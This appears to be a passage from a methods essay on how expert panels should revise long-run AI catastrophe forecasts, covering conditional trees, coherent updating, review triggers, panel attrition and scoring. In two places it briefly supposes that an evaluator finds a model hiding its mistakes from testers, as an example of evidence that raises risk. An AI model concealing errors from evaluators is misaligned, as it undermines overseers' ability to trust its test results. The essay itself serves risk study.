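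Eight superforecasters then rated the questions by *value of information*, which is how much an answer would reduce uncertainty about extinction on average. A question scores well if the event has a reasonable chance of happening and would change the main forecast a lot. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting platforms.

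These ratings come from very few people. The best 2030 question, on whether AI systems will keep many people from voting, travelling or accessing their money, would remove about 3.6% of the uncertainty on average, but most of that average comes from one respondent's figure of 25%. The ratings also measure what forecasters think would change their forecasts, which may differ from what would actually change them.

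McCaslin and colleagues built a tree from the four best questions by asking about all sixteen combinations of answers. In a simplified version with two of the questions, the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk rises from 0.94% to 6.21% if experts come to think that extinction-level pathogens will soon be cheap to make and AI also kills over a million people without an effective response. The superforecasters gave this combination a 2.8% chance. Each added question doubles the number of combinations, and ten questions would have 1,024, so a tree that people fill in by hand has to stay small. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) keeps the set open to the public. It includes the extinction question, four earlier indicators, and a pair of questions linking each indicator to extinction.

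### How a revision passes from one question to another

Suppose a panel has three questions, all invented:

| Question | Forecast | If the previous question resolves yes | If it resolves no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will METR report an 80% time horizon of at least 40 hours by July 2027? | 40% | | |
| Will AI automate coding by the end of 2028? | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Will AI cause a catastrophe by 2050? | 3.8% | 8% | 2% |

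The overall forecast of catastrophe is the average of the two conditional forecasts, weighted by the chance of automated coding:

0.30 × 8% + 0.70 × 2% = 3.8%

METR then reports a 40-hour horizon, and the chance of automated coding rises to 60%. If nothing else has changed, the risk of catastrophe becomes

0.60 × 8% + 0.40 × 2% = 5.6%

A quicker way to get the same result is to multiply the 30-point rise in the chance of automated coding by the 6 points that automated coding adds to the risk of catastrophe, which gives a rise of 0.30 × 6 = 1.8 points. The coding forecast has doubled, but the catastrophe forecast has risen by only about half, because some of the risk doesn't depend on automated coding.

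Leaving the catastrophe forecast at 3.8% would be incoherent. The 60% chance of automated coding already contributes 0.60 × 8% = 4.8%, so the risk without automated coding would have to be negative. Doubling the forecast to 7.6% because the chance of automated coding doubled would also be incoherent. It would require either a 7% risk without automated coding, rather than 2%, or a 93% chance of automated coding, rather than 60%.

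McCaslin and colleagues used a survey that checked answers for this kind of contradiction and prompted people to revise them. People gave the chance of an event, the risk if the event happens, and the overall risk, and the survey flagged their answers if the product of the first two was greater than the third. That check would catch the 3.8% but not the 7.6%. An organiser can catch both by also asking for the risk if the event doesn't happen.

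The catastrophe forecast can still move by a different amount if the forecaster has a reason to change the links. If METR also finds that the new model hides its mistakes from testers, the forecaster might raise the 8% to 10%, which gives an overall risk of 6.8%. Someone who wants to stay at 3.8% could lower the 8% to 5%, but should then explain why automated coding now looks less dangerous. The links also apply as time passes. If uneventful months reduce the chance of automated coding from 30% to 20%, the risk of catastrophe should fall to 3.2%.

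Organisers should check these sums for each person, because a group's averages or medians can fail to add up even when every member's forecasts do. In July 2023, the eight superforecasters gave extinction an average probability of 0.25%. The tree that seven of them completed in 2024 starts at 0.94%. Two had raised their forecasts in between, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%, but those increases would bring the average to about 0.8% at most. The remaining difference probably arises because McCaslin and colleagues averaged the chance of each scenario and the risk in each scenario separately before multiplying them.

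### Fixed rounds and triggered reviews

In a fixed round, everyone answers in the same few weeks whether or not anything has happened. This makes rounds easy to compare and gives people an occasion to lower forecasts whose deadlines are approaching. However, forecasts can go out of date between rounds or even during one. METR's Mythos result, for example, came out three days before LEAP's eighth survey closed. Organisers should therefore record when each person answered. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) does this for its forecasts, some of which were made more than a month apart.

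A programme can instead ask for new forecasts whenever something important happens. This keeps forecasts current but draws attention to dramatic news. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, high-profile failure.

Reviewing forecasts only after alarming news also biases them upward. In the invented set, the catastrophe forecast is 3.8%. It should rise to 5.6% if METR reports a 40-hour horizon by July 2027, which has a 40% chance of happening, and fall to 2.6% if METR doesn't. If the organiser calls a review only in the first case, the forecast will stay at 3.8% in the second, and it will average 4.5% even though every review is sound. A deadline that passes without the event should therefore trigger a review too.

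Even a careful list of triggers will miss much of the news. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, asked eight language models to name events that would shift prices on the prediction market Polymarket. For each of 293 questions, a model had to propose one event that would be settled within a given 30-day window. The researchers then measured how far the price moved around that event, in bits of information:

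| Moment | Average information |
|---|---|
| Event named by the best model | 0.016 bits |
| Random moment in the window | 0.007 bits |
| Largest movement, chosen in hindsight | 0.129 bits |

Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing. Nobody could match the hindsight figure, since some large price movements are noise or surprises. Human experts might also choose better events than these models. But an organiser who waits for listed events will probably leave many forecasts out of date.

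It therefore makes sense to hold regular rounds and add reviews after listed events, limited to the questions that each event affects. The AI-generated forecasts on the Forecasting Research Institute's AIRO dashboard could serve as an extra signal that takes little effort to check, since a large change in them might justify asking people early. They are less suitable for setting the links between questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but lists conditional forecasts as an open challenge.

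### Asking people to reconsider

A review should ask people whether their forecast still holds, and accept "yes" as an answer. The best example is *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues. The non-profit Active Site had run a randomised trial on whether AI models help novices with laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Before the results came out, 77 experts and superforecasters predicted them and estimated the chance of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028.

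The median forecaster expected 27% of novices with AI to complete the three main tasks, but 5% did. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the result. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

If an organiser had insisted on a new number, those 30 people would have had to invent one. Some had good reasons to keep their forecasts unchanged, such as having expected a low success rate or worrying more about trained scientists than about novices. The nine increases are harder to explain. The forecasters had also seen one another's predictions by then, so some may have been responding to their peers rather than to the trial.

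Organisers also have to decide whether to show people their previous forecast. Hiding it adds noise, as it probably did in LEAP's repeated question, but people who can see it may cling to it. A reasonable compromise is to ask for a fresh number first, then show the old forecast and the one implied by the linked questions, and let the person choose a final number. With a large panel, the organiser could show a random half the old forecast first and measure how the two halves' answers differ.

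### Stating in advance what would change a forecast

Active Site wanted forecasters to commit in advance to how the trial's results would change their views. Parry and colleagues also asked about a repeat of the trial with newer models. The median forecast of an outbreak was 0.3% if 5% of novices succeed, 0.7% if AI raises the success rate from 5% to 25%, and 1.3% if half succeed. When someone runs that trial, the organisers can compare each forecaster's revision with the one they said they would make.

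These commitments make it harder to explain away an unwelcome result, and they show which links people really use. McCaslin and colleagues hope to run the same check on their tree when its questions start to resolve in 2030. Nobody has yet shown that stating a response in advance makes the later forecast more accurate.

The commitments should cover every possible result, and coherence requires that their average, weighted by the probability of each result, equal the current forecast. The invented set meets both conditions, since 0.40 × 5.6% + 0.60 × 2.6% = 3.8%.

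The choice of event to trigger a review also needs care. One question in *CruxBench* was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. One model proposed watching for police to identify or arrest a suspect, and another proposed watching for a suspect to be arrested and charged. The market moved substantially when police arrested two people on 25 October (0.135 bits) and hardly at all when prosecutors charged them four days later (0.002 bits). A review triggered by the charges would have come after the market had already moved. For AI questions, this favours triggers such as the first publication of a measurement over an annual report that repeats it.

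A stated response should be a default that the forecaster can override, because results come with details that nobody thought to include in the question. For example, a model might reach the 40-hour horizon only on tasks that resemble its training data. A one-line reason in the log is enough to explain an override.

### One result that bears on several questions

In the invented set, the forecaster can calculate the effect of METR's result on the risk of catastrophe in two ways. The horizon question has resolved yes, which raises the risk from 3.8% to 5.6%. The chance of automated coding has risen from 30% to 60%, which gives the same increase. A forecaster who adds 1.8 points for each counts the same news twice and gets 7.4%, which would be correct only if the chance of automated coding were 90%.

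The correct forecast is 5.6%, because the time horizon matters here only as evidence about automated coding. It is easy to count the same evidence twice when dozens of questions draw on METR's data. Kokotajlo did this to a mild degree in April 2026, when he used the Opus 4.6 result repeatedly. Nobody seems to have measured how often forecasters make this mistake.

An organiser can reduce the risk by keeping a list of new results and naming the question each one affects most directly. Panelists revise that forecast first, then use the links between questions to update the others. A result should directly affect a second question only if it contains separate information about that question, such as a finding that a model hides its mistakes. However, someone has to decide where each result belongs, and a panelist with a different view of AI risk may disagree.

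Shared evidence also affects how likely events are to happen together. Two warning signs that each have a 10% chance will both appear 1% of the time if they are independent, but up to 10% of the time if they have a common cause. This difference matters a lot because the risk in the superforecasters' tree is highest when both warnings come true. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* suggests copulas, functions that describe how variables move together. For a small set of questions, it is simpler to ask about each combination directly, as McCaslin and colleagues did.

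In the formal risk models described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts estimate how each level of performance on a capability test would change the steps in a harmful scenario. If one test informs several steps, an error in that test will bias the estimates for all of them in the same direction, and the final estimate will be less certain than it looks.

### When the measurement or the wording changes

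LEAP's first three waves included a question about the share of American work hours that people do with AI's help. The background information gave the current figure as 2%, and the median expert forecast 18% by 2030. A later version of the same research put the current figure between 1.6% and 6.6%, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* now uses the midpoint, 4.1%. Someone who reached 18% by expecting a ninefold increase should now say 37%, while someone who thought directly about how many hours would involve AI has no reason to change their forecast. An organiser can tell which approach a forecaster took only by reading their reasons or asking them again.

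Small differences in wording can also change the outcome. *CruxBench* compared the events that different models proposed for the same market. Among pairs that were very similar in meaning and set a numerical threshold, 84% used different thresholds and 24% got different yes-or-no answers. The Forecasting Research Institute dropped one LEAP question, on AI use in school lessons, because many panelists had misread it.

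A new benchmark version or a substantial rewording should start a new series of forecasts. To keep the history useful, the organiser can ask the same people to answer both versions once, in the same round. If they give 40% on the old wording and 30% on the new, the 10-point gap is due to the wording, and a later forecast of 35% on the new wording is an increase from 30% rather than a decrease from 40%. Panelists also have to restate any conditional forecasts that involve the question. These extra answers make the survey longer, so they aren't worth collecting when the only change is a corrected typo.

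### When the panel changes

A group's forecast can change when its membership changes, even if nobody changes their mind. If 100 panelists give catastrophe an average probability of 4%, and 20 sceptics whose average is 1% leave, the average of the remaining 80 is 4.75%. In LEAP, the number of experts who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second, then by 4% before the third. About half of the variation in experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between people and the other half from each person's own uncertainty, so the group's forecast depends partly on who answers.

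LEAP weights its results so that the respondents match the people it invited. In the first wave, 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk seriously, compared with 14% of those invited. Giving these respondents less weight made little difference to the results. This adjustment works only for characteristics that organisers can observe, so it wouldn't correct for people leaving because they find the questions silly.

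The clearest measure of revision is the change among people who answered both times, which is how the Forecasting Research Institute reported the shift in LEAP's forecasts of AI's impact. An organiser should publish that number separately from the change in the whole panel. It can still be biased, because the people who stay may be those who follow AI most closely and revise most. An organiser can also compare the original members with newcomers. If the two groups are similar but give very different answers, the original members may be sticking to their old forecasts.

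Changes in a panel's membership can even change the outcome of a question. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI question depends on whether most LEAP panelists agree that AGI exists. If enthusiasts replace sceptics over the next decade, AGI will arrive earlier by this definition. Naming the judges in advance would fix this for a few years, but if the deadline is 2100, the organiser would also need rules for replacing them.

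### When a question resolves years early

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* contains a conditional forecast whose condition was met almost immediately. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

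Someone who held both median views should then have raised their forecast to 1.5%, unless they had learned something else. Parry and colleagues' first survey took place after that and used a somewhat broader definition of an outbreak. Its median was again 0.3%, without the fivefold increase that the earlier group had said they would make. The participants may have been different people, so this doesn't show that anyone ignored their own link.

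There are several innocent explanations. Experts may have decided that the test was a poor guide to danger once they saw a model pass it. They may also have expected better safeguards, which the first study found could reverse most of the increase in risk. To find out, the organisers would have had to ask the original participants again soon after April 2025, while they could still explain what had changed.

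An early result also contains more information than is built into the link. In the invented set, the 60% chance of automated coding averages over every case in which METR reports a 40-hour horizon by July 2027. If METR reports it in January, progress is probably faster than in most of those cases, and the forecast should go above 60%.

When a question resolves early, the organiser needs to replace it. The median expert in LEAP's first wave expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, but AI was well past that by September 2026. Since little is left to forecast on that test, the organiser should add a new question about a harder one. The old question should stay on display, as resolved and cancelled questions do at Bright Line Watch, because a list of only open questions would leave out the forecasts that went wrong fastest.

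One early event can also settle several entries, as a Millennium Prize solution in 2026 does for LEAP's 2030 and 2040 deadlines. An analyst who counts the two entries as independent misses will exaggerate how much the panel got wrong.

### Judging revisions before the long questions resolve

An organiser can learn something about the quality of revisions well before 2050, but each method has blind spots.

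The most obvious way to check long-run forecasters is to score them on short-term questions. The 2022 tournament on existential risk had 172 questions, of which 38 had resolved by 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared participants' accuracy on these with their long-run risk forecasts and found correlations close to zero. Accurate and inaccurate forecasters gave similar risk estimates, so weighting people by accuracy would hardly have changed the tournament's estimate. *Long range subjective probability* summarises earlier research by Tetlock, which found that experts were less accurate about more distant events, and that the rate of decline varied by region, period and type of outcome. Short-term questions are more useful when they are part of the tree, like the one about the 40-hour horizon, but they can't show whether a forecaster is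 right that automated coding would be dangerous.

Belief movement can show whether forecasters revise too much or too little, even without any outcomes. *CruxBench* includes a simpler check of the same kind. Dai and colleagues took 2,088 pairs of market prices from before and after an event and sorted them into ten groups by the first price. In every group, the average price after the event was within one percentage point of the average before. A panel could run this check on forecasts from successive rounds. But in a linked set, one piece of news moves many forecasts at once, so 50 forecast streams may contain no more information than a handful of independent ones. Streams that start as low as 3.8% also add little information, and neither check would detect a forecaster who never looks at an important kind of evidence.

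Once some questions have resolved, the economists' regression of errors on revisions can show whether people revised their forecasts too far, but only if the revisions responded to many separate pieces of news. Twenty questions that all moved because of one METR report, and all resolved according to whether the trend continued, are close to a single observation. Noise and changes of trend can also distort the result, as they can with economic forecasts.

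The last method is to keep a copy of each forecast before revising it and later compare the scores of the two versions. If the revised probability is correct, the expected improvement in the Brier score is twice the square of the change. A move from 30% to 60% gives an expected improvement of 2 × 0.3² = 0.18, which would show up over a moderate number of independent questions. A move from 3.8% to 5.6% gives 0.0006, which no panel could detect. This comparison can therefore test revisions to the automated coding question but not to the catastrophe question.

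An untouched forecast is also too easy to beat on questions with deadlines, because anyone who lowers their number as time runs out will usually do better. A fairer comparison includes one copy of the forecast that falls automatically as time passes and another that changes only as the forecaster's stated links between questions require. If people's actual revisions do no better than the second copy, their extra judgement adds nothing. In the 2022 tournament, even the participants' median forecast, which was about one standard deviation more accurate than individuals, didn't clearly outperform a simple rule that extended the current trend.

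### A protocol

In this table, "tested directly" means that a study of forecasters measured the effect in question, though seldom on AI and never over decades.

| Rule | Basis |
|---|---|
| Train panelists to use past cases before they make their first forecast. | **Tested directly** in the Good Judgment Project's randomised training course. |
| Save every forecast with its date and exact wording. | **Tested directly** in research on hindsight bias. |
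| Reward accuracy and never the number of revisions. | **Tested directly**, but only as part of a package, in the Good Judgment Project's accountability experiment. |
| Interview experts to find the questions that link to the main one. | **Tested directly**, with eight superforecasters rating how informative the questions were. |
| Ask each person for both conditional forecasts, and show them the overall forecast these imply. | **Inferred from other fields.** Probability theory requires the numbers to agree, and more consistent language models tend to forecast better. |
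| Hold a round every three months, and review linked questions within two weeks of a listed event or a missed deadline. | **Judgement.** Tournament questions were too short to settle this. |
| Ask whether the forecast still holds, and accept an unchanged one. | **Judgement.** |
| Record beforehand how each expected result would change each forecast, and ask for a reason if the forecaster later departs from it. | **Judgement.** Forecasters can do this, but nobody has measured whether it helps. |
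| Apply each new result to the question it affects most directly, and let the links do the rest. | **Inferred from other fields**, mainly the statistics of dependent evidence. |
| Start a new stream after a change of benchmark or wording, and have the same people answer both versions once. | **Inferred from other fields**, mainly survey research and METR's change of task suite. |
| Report revisions by people who answered both rounds separately from changes in membership. | **Inferred from other fields**, mainly survey research. |
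| When a question resolves early, ask the same people about the linked questions at once, and add a harder replacement. | **Judgement.** |
| Score revised forecasts against unrevised copies, and count questions that depend on the same news as one. | **Inferred from other fields**, mainly economic forecasting. |
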